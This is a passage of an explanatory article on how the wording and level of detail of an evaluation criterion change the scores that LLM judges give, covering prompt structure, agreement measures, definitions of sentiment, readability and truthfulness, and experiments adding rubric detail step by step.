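# How the wording of an evaluation criterion changes the scores an LLM judge gives

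## How a language model is asked for a score

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. Given a request such as "rate this summary from 1 to 5", it produces a number. Researchers and companies use LLMs in place of human raters to score thousands of summaries, chatbot answers or essays. A model used this way is called an LLM judge or, in some papers, an "autorater" or "evaluator".

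The criterion is the quality that the judge rates, such as readability. It stands in for a construct, the property the evaluator cares about, such as whether patients will understand a leaflet. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026), a guide to documenting LLM judges, links the two through a series of steps borrowed from political science. The evaluator chooses one definition of a concept, builds an indicator for it (the judge and its prompt), and gets scores. The measurement is valid if people can interpret the scores as statements about the chosen definition. Rewording the criterion changes the indicator, and may also change the definition being measured without the evaluator noticing.

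### The parts of a judge prompt

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, split the prompt into a task description, the item to be judged, an optional reference answer with its score, and a rubric. Chehbouni and colleagues also list a role ("you are an impartial judge"), worked examples and an output format, and they mark the definition of the criterion as optional. For the effect of wording, these parts matter most:

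| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "You will read a summary of a medical study and score it." |
| Text to be rated | the summary itself |
| Criterion name | "Readability" |
| Definition | "how easily an adult without medical training can follow the text" |
| Level descriptions | "3: the reader gets the main result but loses some of the steps" |
| Scale | whole numbers from 1 to 5 |
| Output format | "Answer with one number." |

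A rubric combines a definition with level descriptions or a list of checkable items, and sometimes includes examples. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from education research between holistic rubrics, which require one overall score, and analytic rubrics, which require a separate score for each component. The rubrics in *GIM* (2026), a test of models on tasks that mix several skills, are checklists in which each item tests exactly one aspect of an answer and is scored independently of the others.

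The output format can affect the score. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), the judge writes feedback and then a rating from 0 to 4. One of the formats in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) puts the verdict before the explanation, and another leaves the explanation empty. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the score only if it comes before the score.

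Some researchers calculate the rating from the model's probabilities instead of using the score it prints. Huynh and colleagues average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to a score of 3, 0.6 to 4 and 0.1 to 5, the rating is 3.8.

### One criterion at five levels of detail

The level of detail is how much the prompt says about the criterion. Here is an invented readability prompt that grows from nothing to an expert rubric. The bare request:

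> Rate this text from 1 to 5. Answer with one number.

With the name of the criterion:

> Rate the readability of this text from 1 to 5. Answer with one number.

With a short definition:

> Rate the readability of this text from 1 to 5. Readability means how easily an adult without specialist training can follow the text. Answer with one number.

With level descriptions, which go in before the last sentence:

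> 1: Only a specialist can follow the text.
> 2: A general reader understands the topic but not the result.
> 3: A general reader understands the main result but misses some of the steps.
> 4: A general reader follows everything except one or two terms.
> 5: A general reader follows everything on the first reading.

The expert rubric keeps all of this and adds rules for hard cases and scored examples:

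> A technical term counts against the text only if the text does not explain it. Ignore how interesting the subject is. Do not use readability formulas.
> Example, score 1: "ARDS onset was assessed by GC-MS of exhaled VOCs." Reason: the sentence depends on unexplained abbreviations.
> Example, score 5: "Doctors may be able to spot a serious lung disease by testing a patient's breath." Reason: the sentence uses everyday words and contains one idea.

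If the prompt only asks for a score, a judge could reasonably score accuracy, style or general merit. Naming the criterion narrows this down but leaves the reader unspecified, so a paper that is clear to chemists might get a 5 or a 1. The definition specifies the reader. Only the level descriptions mark where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and the rules and examples cover cases that the descriptions leave open.

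Published prompts do not follow this sequence exactly. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compares a generic request for "quality", the same request with only the criterion's name added, and a full rubric. The generic prompt already labels 1 as "bad" and 5 as "very good". In the printed example, adding the rubric also removes those labels, so the last step changes two things at once. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), the starting prompt names several qualities, such as helpfulness, depth and creativity. One variant adds one more criterion to that list, and another inserts a scored example.

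Adding detail to a criterion can also introduce a quality other than the one being measured. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) used three prompts to have language models score the readability of plain-language summaries of science. All three prompts describe only the two ends of the scale. One adds guidelines from the American Society for Cell Biology, which advise writers to avoid jargon but also to stress the importance of public support for research, which a summary can omit and still be readable. The models tended to give lower scores to summaries that did not meet the listed conditions.

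### Four things a new wording can do to the scores

A score shift is the difference between the scores that one judge gives the same text under two prompts. These shifts can form different patterns across a set of texts. Suppose a panel of people rates five texts from 1 to 10, and one judge rates the same texts on that scale under four wordings. The numbers are invented.

| Ratings | A | B | C | D | E |
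|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Original wording | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Strict wording | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Stretched wording | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Reshuffled wording | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Under the strict wording, every score drops by two points, so the average falls from 6 to 4 but the order of the texts stays the same. Someone who only wants the most readable text would therefore pick the same one under either wording. The change does matter to someone who reports the average, or who publishes only texts that score at least 5, since four texts pass under the original wording and two under the strict one.

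Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, has a name for this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fit a model with a separate term for each rater's severity. In their model the log-odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores equal

$$\theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

where θ is the quality of the text, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of the dimension (coherence, say) and τ the difficulty of that step on the scale. A wording that makes the judge stricter would act like a larger ρ. Real shifts are rarely as clean as the invented one, because a text that already has a 1 cannot go lower, and a strong downward shift therefore squeezes scores together at the bottom.

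The stretched wording doubles the gap between the best and the worst text but leaves the average at 6 and the ranking unchanged. A judge's scores can also cluster on a few values. In *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025), a judge rated readability from 0 to 100, and 81.30% of its scores on one dataset fell on three values.

Researchers can remove differences in the level and spread of scores after scoring. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) gave Cachola and colleagues' three prompts to six judges and expressed each judge's scores as standard deviations from that judge's long-run average. All three prompts then showed the same trend in conference abstracts over the years. This method is sound for studying a trend, but it can't show how readable the abstracts are in absolute terms.

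Under the reshuffled wording, A and B swap places in the ranking, and so do D and E. The judge gives the same five scores as before, so the average and spread don't change.

The remaining effect, on agreement with humans, is separate from all of these. The people ranked A above B and E above D. The judge matches them only on D and E with the original wording, and only on A and B with the reshuffled wording, so agreement with the people is the same even though the rankings differ. If only A and B had traded places, agreement would have become perfect. Agreement among judges is also separate from agreement with humans, since several judges can make the same mistake.

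### Same meaning, new meaning and plain noise

Whether a score shift is a fault depends on the edit that caused it. A same-meaning edit changes wording, order or layout and should leave every score unchanged. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark for this kind of stability, pairs "Is this statement factually correct?" with "Is the following statement accurate?". A meaning-changing edit alters the criterion, for example by replacing "an adult without medical training" with "a practising doctor". Some scores should change after such an edit, and if none do, the judge probably isn't using that part of the criterion.

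It is not always clear whether a new wording keeps a criterion's meaning or changes it. Bellibatlu and colleagues explicitly assume that their rephrasings keep the same meaning, but concede that a rephrasing may shift the implicit threshold for a "yes" even when the question is the same. Added detail is harder to classify. If the old prompt contained only the word "readability", a new definition picks one of several things the word might have meant, so it's unclear what keeping the same meaning would require. Examples raise a similar problem. While evaluating a financial assistant, Li and colleagues noticed that one sample answer worth 4 points moved the scores of unrelated answers.

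Rerun noise is the variation in a model's answers when it gets the same prompt again. A model picks each token from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but hosted models can still vary. Bellibatlu and colleagues used temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it, and their 25 judges still repeated their own coherence ratings between 63% and 100% of the time.

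Unless a judge is also rerun on identical prompts, noise in its ratings can be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence rating under two wordings for 66.8% of texts, and one hosted version of DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 62.8%. On identical prompts, Llama repeated its rating every time, but DeepSeek did so only 63.0% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract the agreement between wordings from this self-agreement, which gives a loss of 33.2 percentage points for Llama and 0.2 for DeepSeek. They do not interpret the loss when self-agreement is below 90%, because a judge that noisy has little agreement left for a change in wording to reduce. DeepSeek's 0.2 therefore doesn't show that wording has no effect on its ratings.

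Repeating each question is another way to separate the effect of wording from random noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges answer each of ten questions 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdicts under the two prompts matched on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. Taking the majority removes much of the noise, but when a judge is almost evenly split on a question, the majority can still change by chance.

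### The measures

The mean absolute difference is the average size of the score shifts, ignoring whether they go up or down. Between the original and the reshuffled wording, the shifts are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.8. The share of changed verdicts is the fraction of scores or labels that differ at all, here four in five, or 80%. A one-point shift counts the same as a five-point shift in this measure.

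When a judge gives nearly every text the same yes/no verdict, the share of verdicts that match across two wordings can overstate its consistency. A judge that answers "yes" 90% of the time under both wordings would agree with itself on 82% of texts by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If that judge agrees with itself on 91% of texts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

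Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. To compute it, we subtract the average of each set from its scores, multiply the paired differences, add up the products and divide by the total that a perfect line would give. For the people's scores and the scores from the original wording, the products add up to 9 and a perfect line would give 10, so the correlation is 0.9. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

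Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores. Five texts form ten pairs. People's scores and the judge's scores under the original wording put nine pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Judges often give two texts the same score, and a version called tau-b adjusts for such ties. If people give three texts scores of 1, 2 and 3 and the judge gives them 3, 3 and 4, two pairs agree and one is tied, so tau-b is 0.82. Huynh and colleagues chose a measure of this type because judges' scores are often shifted or bunched compared with people's.

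Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely raters' scores agree, and it works for any number of raters, even with some ratings missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to texts at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. If the original and strict wordings are treated as two raters, their scores for the same text always differ by 2, so the observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between two scores drawn at random from all ten is 6.67. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/6.67 = 0.4, although the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.

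| Compared with the original wording | Strict | Stretched | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of changed scores | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Of the three rewordings, the strict one changes the scores most as measured by mean absolute difference, and the reshuffled one does as measured by tau. Scores from all four wordings, including the original, correlate with the human ratings at 0.9, so an evaluator who checked only that correlation would have no reason to prefer one wording to another.

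## What a definition has to settle: sentiment, readability and truthfulness

When correlation with human ratings can't determine which wording to use, the evaluator has to choose on other grounds, starting with what the scores should measure.

### From a broad concept to a scoring instruction

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in *LLJ Cards* in more detail. In its terms, systematization means choosing a definition (the systematized concept), which must be tied to things a person could observe. Operationalization means building an instrument, such as a judge prompt, from that definition.

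Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then a definition of demeaning text. The definition is still too broad to count with, so they use patterns from research on language that a reader can spot, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. They ask who should do the counting only after settling what to count. A disabled reader could object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but couldn't raise that objection if the prompt were only "rate how demeaning this text is", because it has no list.

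Many evaluations go from a broad concept to a measurement instrument without first defining the concept in detail. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both offer only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as one, and could reach opposite answers. An LLM judge given only the name of a criterion must also interpret it, and the evaluator sees only the resulting number. If the number looks wrong, the evaluator can't tell whether the concept was badly chosen or the prompt measures it badly.

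Chehbouni and colleagues want evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a judge, so that they don't base the definition on what the judge can do. They also advise taking criteria from earlier expert work where possible, explaining how any new definition was validated, and checking an existing one again before using it for a new task. In one of their cases, researchers collecting preferences for safety training deliberately left "harmlessness" undefined to encourage diverse views, but later work found that preference datasets still tend to reflect Western and majority perspectives.

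In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways that even a written definition can fail. It may be clear but differ from what other people mean by the same term, or it may be too vague for raters to know what to assess, as when fluency is defined as "Whether the target is fluent". Adding detail can make a definition less vague, but a long and precise definition can still differ from other people's.

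### Sentiment: whose feeling, and about what?

Researchers have written a huge amount about sentiment analysis but agree little on what sentiment is. *Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023), an overview of reviews of the field, found that explicit definitions were rare. Twenty reviews only implied a meaning by describing what researchers analyse, and 11 gave a circular definition, an uninformative one or none. One circular definition described the aim of sentiment analysis as classifying the sentiment expressed in a text.

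Li and Hovy (2015), in *Reflections on Sentiment/Opinion Analysis*, treat sentiment as the author's attitude towards something, such as a product, or towards one facet of it, such as its price. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes it as "attitude or emotional tone" with respect to a topic, but a text's attitude and its emotional tone can differ. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (2024) calls common textbook definitions "double barreled", the survey researcher's term for a single question that covers two things.

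Here is an invented review of a veterinary clinic:

> Our dog died on Tuesday. The staff at Hill Road were kind to her right to the end.

On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), these scores are all defensible:

| What "sentiment" means | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's feeling | 1 | The writer is grieving |
| The writer's attitude to the clinic | 5 | The clinic gets only praise |
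| The feeling of a pet owner who reads it | 2 | The news is sad, with some comfort |

The last definition works only because it names a reader. The review might please the clinic's manager, which would justify a 4. A judge that balanced the death against the praise could give it a 3, the same score a parking notice would get, although nothing in the review is neutral. The clinic probably wants the score for the writer's attitude, while a researcher studying grief would want the score for the writer's feeling.

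The evaluator also has to decide whether to score sentiment for the whole text or for each feature it discusses. A phone review that praises the camera and complains about the battery is positive about one and negative about the other, so a single score for the whole review needs a rule for combining them.

### Readability: form, comprehension and the reader

Belem and colleagues trace three lines of research that use the word "readability". One treats it as surface difficulty, measured by word length, word frequency and similar counts. Another adds syntax and how well the parts of a text connect. The third combines features of the text with its information content.

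*The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) makes finer distinctions among its 111 criteria, which are mostly derived from surveys of published evaluations. It defines readability as the kind of reading ease that formulas estimate, so short words and sentences help. Fluency is how well the text flows, and a string of short, repetitive sentences can be readable without being fluent. Understandability is whether people can understand the text at all, which researchers often test with comprehension questions, and clarity is whether they can understand it easily. Under these definitions, the readability prompt in the previous section, about "how easily an adult without specialist training can follow the text", describes clarity.

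Take two true statements from algebra:

> Each field is a ring. Not each ring is a field.

The Flesch Reading Ease formula gives a score of

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

With 5.5 words per sentence and one syllable per word, the text has a readability score of about 117, while very easy texts usually score between 90 and 100. A judge told to rate sentence form should therefore give it a 5. If the criterion is comprehension by a ten-year-old, the right rating is 1, because the child can read every word aloud and still think the text is about grass and jewellery. If the reader is a mathematician, the rating should be 5 again. A prompt leaves the rating open unless it specifies both whether to judge form or comprehension and which reader to assume.

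People who rate readability consider content as well as form. Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons raters gave for assigning 90 explanations to an elementary, high school or graduate level. Wording was the most common reason, but raters also gave reasons that a syllable count doesn't capture. They justified the two higher levels by where a topic comes in the school curriculum, and often justified the elementary level by the presence of examples and analogies.

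The same study used Kendall's tau-b to compare 23 measures with human labels on five sets of texts. The table gives absolute values for four of the measures, because some give higher scores to harder texts and others to easier ones. The first two are small models from one family, one trained to rate "readability" and the other "professionalism". The LLM judge is Llama 3.3 70B.

| Texts | "Readability" model | "Professionalism" model | Flesch-Kincaid Reading Ease | LLM judge, 0–100 |
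|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Explanations curated by people | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| School science solutions | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

The model named for readability had an average rank of 21.0 among the 23 measures, behind plain counts of words and sentences, while the professionalism model had an average rank of 4.2. Their definitions help explain the gap. The readability model assesses clarity, coherence, vocabulary and sentence structure. Belem and colleagues suspect that nearly all the texts were clear and coherent enough to land in the same class, and a measure that gives every text the same score can't correlate with the labels. Professionalism is defined as the expertise a reader needs,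 which is nearly what four of the five datasets label, since they grade texts by school level or intended complexity. Someone who picked a measure by its name would therefore have picked badly, although the low correlations don't show that the readability model fails by its own definition.

Llama also judged readability by different features under two prompts. When it scored texts from 0 to 100, it marked them down for numbers and proper names such as "The Barber of Seville". When it chose between the three school levels, it reacted more to scientific terms, complicated sentences and equations. The prompts differed in both their scales and their instructions, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

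### Truthfulness: true to what?

Belz and colleagues distinguish factual truth, which concerns the real world and may require a rater to resolve conflicting sources, from relative factual accuracy, where the rater accepts whatever a given source states. The word "accurate", which appears in one of JudgeSense's paired questions, could mean either. Fidelity to a source can also be defined in more than one way. A summary that adds a true fact from elsewhere may be consistent with its source, since it doesn't contradict it, but it fails a check for added content.

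A sentence can also be true and leave a false impression. Suppose a press release announces that 90% of people who took a sleeping pill in a trial slept better. It leaves out that a dummy pill did just as well. A judge has to rate this summary of the press release:

> In a trial, 90% of people who took the pill slept better.

The scores depend on the definition and on what the trial really found:

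| What "truthful" means | The trial found 90% | The trial found 60% and the company inflated it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the press release | 5 | 5 |
| True about the trial | 5 | 1 |
| Leaves no false impression | 1 | 1 |

If the company did inflate the figure and the summary's writer corrected it to 60%, the summary would be true but unfaithful to its source, so the first two scores in the last column would swap.

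The definition also determines what else the judge needs. It needs the press release in the prompt to check fidelity, and the trial's results, from memory, a search or the evaluator, to check truth. Whether the sentence misleads depends on what readers will conclude from it, so the prompt should identify those readers. A patient would probably conclude that the pill works, whereas a statistician might ask about the dummy pill.

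### One name for many qualities in published research

Human evaluation had this problem long before LLM judges. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people assessed computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria under 204 names. The researchers grouped the evaluations into 71 distinct criteria according to what each seemed to have measured. They based this on the paper's definition and the question put to raters, where they could find them.

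The same name was often used for different criteria, and the same criterion often went by different names. "Fluency" covered 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, "readability" 10, "coherence" 8 and "clarity" 4. Fifty of the questions put to raters mixed several criteria, for example by asking about fluency and grammar at once. Of the 478 evaluations, 279 (58%) included no definition.

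These counts depend on difficult judgements, partly because the papers often gave annotators little information. In a test on ten other papers, nine annotators working separately reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12 on which criterion an evaluation measured, and the five who agreed most reached 0.25. The team improved its guidelines afterwards, but the figures of 71 and 15 are still best read as estimates.

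Belz and colleagues illustrate the confusion with three papers that all report "fluency". In the first, the only explanation is that it involved "judging the question fluency". In the second, fluency means that a text is grammatical and well formed, and in the third it means correct grammar and correct logic. "The number seven is older than its own mother" would be fluent by the second definition but not by the third.

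More recent papers also tend not to say what their metrics measure. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. In a sample of 50 papers, only 21% to 36% of the mentions of automatic metrics included the criterion the metric measured. These percentages cover automatic metrics in general, so we can't tell from them how many judge prompts lack a definition.

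Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 compared it with human ratings. In a hand-annotated subset of 70 papers, the median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. These correlations don't show whether the judges are worse at the narrower criteria or whether they and the human raters understood the criteria's names differently.

### When a changed score is an error

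A score is right or wrong only relative to a definition, so a shift in score between two definitions is not an error. The sentences about fields and rings get a 5 for form and a 1 for how easily a child could understand them, and both scores are correct because they describe different properties.

This argument works only if both definitions have been stated. An evaluator can't use it to defend a score from a judge that was given only the criterion's name, because there is no stated definition to check the score against. The judge must also have applied the definitions it was given, and a change in scores doesn't show that by itself. Wallach and colleagues describe this in terms of convergent validity, the expectation that two instruments for the same concept give similar results. If the systematized concept is the same and the results differ, at least one instrument is flawed. If the concepts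 also differ, the gap may come from the concepts, the instruments or both.

An evaluator can separate these with texts chosen for the purpose. "The cat is on the mat" should get a 5 both for form and for comprehension by a child, so if its score changes with the definition, something other than the definition's meaning caused the change. The algebra sentences' scores should change in a known direction, and an unchanged score is an error.

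Hu and colleagues found signs of that failure when GPT-3.5 rated summaries on four criteria. Its scores for different criteria usually correlated with each other much more strongly than the human experts' scores did, and its ratings on one criterion sometimes matched the experts' ratings on a different criterion better than their ratings on the same one. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the result is mainly a reason to run the check on current judges.

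The main objection to the argument is that people compare scores by their labels. Suppose one company rates its leaflets on sentence form and reports a readability of 4.6, while another rates comprehension by patients and reports 3.1. A buyer who sees only the scores and the word "readability" will prefer the first company's leaflets, and may be wrong to, even though both judges scored correctly. Readers of research often seem to be in the same position, since most of the evaluations Howcroft and colleagues examined gave no definition.

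The harm done by a shared name depends on whether the definitions behind it lead to different decisions. Belz and colleagues expect two good evaluations of the same criterion to agree, most of the time, on which of two systems is better. If sentence form and comprehension always favoured the same leaflets, sharing a name would do little harm. Belem and colleagues' results give some idea of how often the two disagree. On explanations written by GPT-4, the Flesch-Kincaid formula and the human labels had a tau of 0.35. Without ties, they would rank about a third of all pairs of texts in opposite orders. This is a rough guide because the labels contain many ties, and averages over many texts may agree better than single texts do.

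I find no way for the first argument to answer this objection while the definition stays unpublished.

 

Both scores are still correct, but a reader can't tell what each one measures. Howcroft and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report the criterion's name, its definition and the exact question put to raters. Belz and colleagues also propose standard names, so that "readability" would mean the same thing everywhere. But their catalogue describes what researchers already measure, so a hospital that cares about frightened patients reading a leaflet at home may still have to write its own definition.

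*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that vague criteria can lower agreement between human raters, but that well-specified human evaluation costs more. With an LLM judge, a longer definition adds only a few tokens to the prompt for each text. Most of the work is in agreeing on the definition and checking that the scores follow it.

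## Experiments that add detail to the criterion step by step

Researchers test whether scores depend on a criterion's definition by having a judge score the same texts with increasingly detailed descriptions of the criterion. For common criteria such as fluency, the added detail has changed scores surprisingly little. The name alone seems to convey most of the instruction, probably because the judge's training data contain many discussions of what fluency is. A longer prompt makes more difference when it contains information the judge doesn't already have, such as what one patient's treatment plan has to include.

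Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that are far behind current ones, so their exact figures no longer apply. The 2026 experiments used newer judges but compared fewer steps, and the two most informative are about medicine.

### From no prompt to a full rubric

Murugadoss and colleagues ran such a sequence on 34 criteria from eight datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, stories and worked solutions, all with human ratings. Each judge scored the texts under the three prompts described earlier: generic, criterion name and full rubric. The team took the rubrics from the human raters' guidelines.

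They also tried scoring with no prompt at all, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

$$(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

where each p is the probability that the model gives to a token after the ones before it. Suppose the four tokens of a short text have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens every time. Ordinary, grammatical prose tends to have low perplexity, and here low perplexity counts as high quality. No criterion enters the calculation, so a text gets the same number for fluency as for empathy. If that number matches human ratings as well as a judge's scores do, the judge may be rewarding familiar-looking text and making little use of the criterion.

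The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings:

| Judge | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

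Across the six judges, adding the criterion's name raised the correlation by about 0.04 on average. Replacing the name with a rubric that defined the criterion and described every score added less than 0.02. The rubric barely raised the correlation for GPT-4 Turbo and lowered it for Phi-3, but raised it by more than 0.05 each for Llama 3 8B and Mistral, the two weakest judges by this measure.

The gains were also concentrated in three of the eight datasets. The full rubric raised the correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340 on two collections of stories, and from 0.349 to 0.392 on a collection of reasoning problems. On the other five datasets, it changed the correlation by 0.014 or less in either direction. The story datasets include criteria such as surprise and relatedness, whose meaning a judge would have trouble guessing from the name alone.

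Individual criteria varied much more than these averages suggest. The first three rows below combine several judges, and the last covers only GPT-4 Turbo. Groundedness is roughly whether a chat reply uses the facts supplied for it.

| Criterion | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
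| Harmlessness | 1.000 | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.928 |
| Groundedness (GPT-4 Turbo) | – | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.318 |

For readability, naming the criterion in the prompt brought the scores somewhat closer to the human ratings, but adding the rubric hardly helped. Perplexity matched the human readability ratings more than twice as well as any prompt did. For fluency, the content of the prompt made no difference. For groundedness, GPT-4 Turbo's scores matched the human ratings less well when the prompt included the rubric.

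Harmlessness looks like the great success for detailed rubrics, but I'd be wary of it.

A correlation of exactly 1.000 between perplexity and human ratings is hard to believe unless it was calculated from very few texts, since any two points lie on a straight line. If so, the rise from 0.749 to 0.928 could also come from a handful of cases.

None of these figures reveals whether the rubric made the judges stricter, since Pearson correlation ignores a shift that applies to every score.

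### Longer prompts and lower scores

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o short, normal and long prompts for rating paragraph-length answers to factual questions. The short prompt produced noticeably more scores above 4. Most of GPT-4o's scores were around 3, while most of the human ratings were around 5, so the short prompt's scores were closer to the human ratings, at least in level. The three prompts differed in overall length, so the criterion's definition may not have caused the shift.

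A second experiment by the same team better isolates the effect of the criteria. The full prompt had four parts: the task, a description of the data, the output format and the criteria. The criteria covered accuracy and informativeness and described each score, so that an answer with "half correct information" earned three stars for accuracy. Adding the criteria to a prompt with the other three parts raised the average Kendall correlation with human ratings by 0.07. A prompt with the full criteria also did 0.03 better than one with a shortened version.

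The second of those gains is no bigger than the effect of reordering the prompt. Five of the team's prompts contained the same four parts in different orders, and the best order also beat the worst by 0.03. Including any criteria raised the correlation for the answers of six of the seven models that GPT-4o rated, but lowered it by 0.11 for Llama 3 8B's answers.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) gives a better idea of how much incidental wording can matter. Six models read only the titles and abstracts of 2,780 health and life science articles and scored their research quality from one to four stars. The models always had the detailed guidelines from the UK's national research assessment, and only the short request after the guidelines changed, across 58 versions. Their scores were compared with one researcher's own scores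 for the same articles.

With Gemma 3 as the judge, a plain request to score the article from one to four stars gave a correlation of about 0.35. Similar requests that mentioned that the score was based on the title and abstract gave about 0.20, although the added information was true. For ChatGPT 4.1-mini, the requests with that phrase worked best. Across all 58 versions, those that worked better for Gemma 3 tended to work worse for ChatGPT (a correlation of −0.68).

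When an experiment uses only one wording per level of detail, as Murugadoss and colleagues did, a difference of 0.02 between a name and a rubric could easily come from the phrasing of the two prompts. Writing several versions of each prompt and averaging their scores would be more reliable. In tests on research quality, the mean score over the 58 requests correlated better with the benchmark than any single request did for all five models other than Gemma 3. Llama 4 Scout's correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.40 with single requests and reached 0.45 with the average.

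### Damaging a text to see which scores fall

Agreement with human ratings also can't show what a judge reacts to. To examine this, Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good texts and made 18 damaged versions of each, including one with spelling mistakes, one with its sentences in the wrong order and one that contradicted the source. Each alteration targeted one quality. Spelling mistakes, for instance, should lower the score for grammaticality but not the score for coherence.

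The judges rated the texts on 11 criteria, each with five descriptions. For readability, these were roughly:

- Name only: whether the text is readable.
- Simplified: whether it is well written, logical and clear.
- Default: whether the sentences are grammatical, natural and clear, and connect logically.
- Detailed: the default, plus faults to look for, such as repetition and unsuitable conjunctions.
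- List: the default, plus a description of each score from 1 to 5.

These criteria differ in detail, but even the longest doesn't specify who the reader is, which mattered most for the algebra sentences in the previous section.

GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically under all five, though more detail made its scores fall somewhat further when they were supposed to fall. Detail had no consistent effect when scores were supposed to stay the same. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell with the detailed descriptions. The original texts scored around 5, so the largest possible drop is about 4 points.

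| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Readability | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 3.06 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Contradicts the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.95 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
| Adds unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 2.17 |

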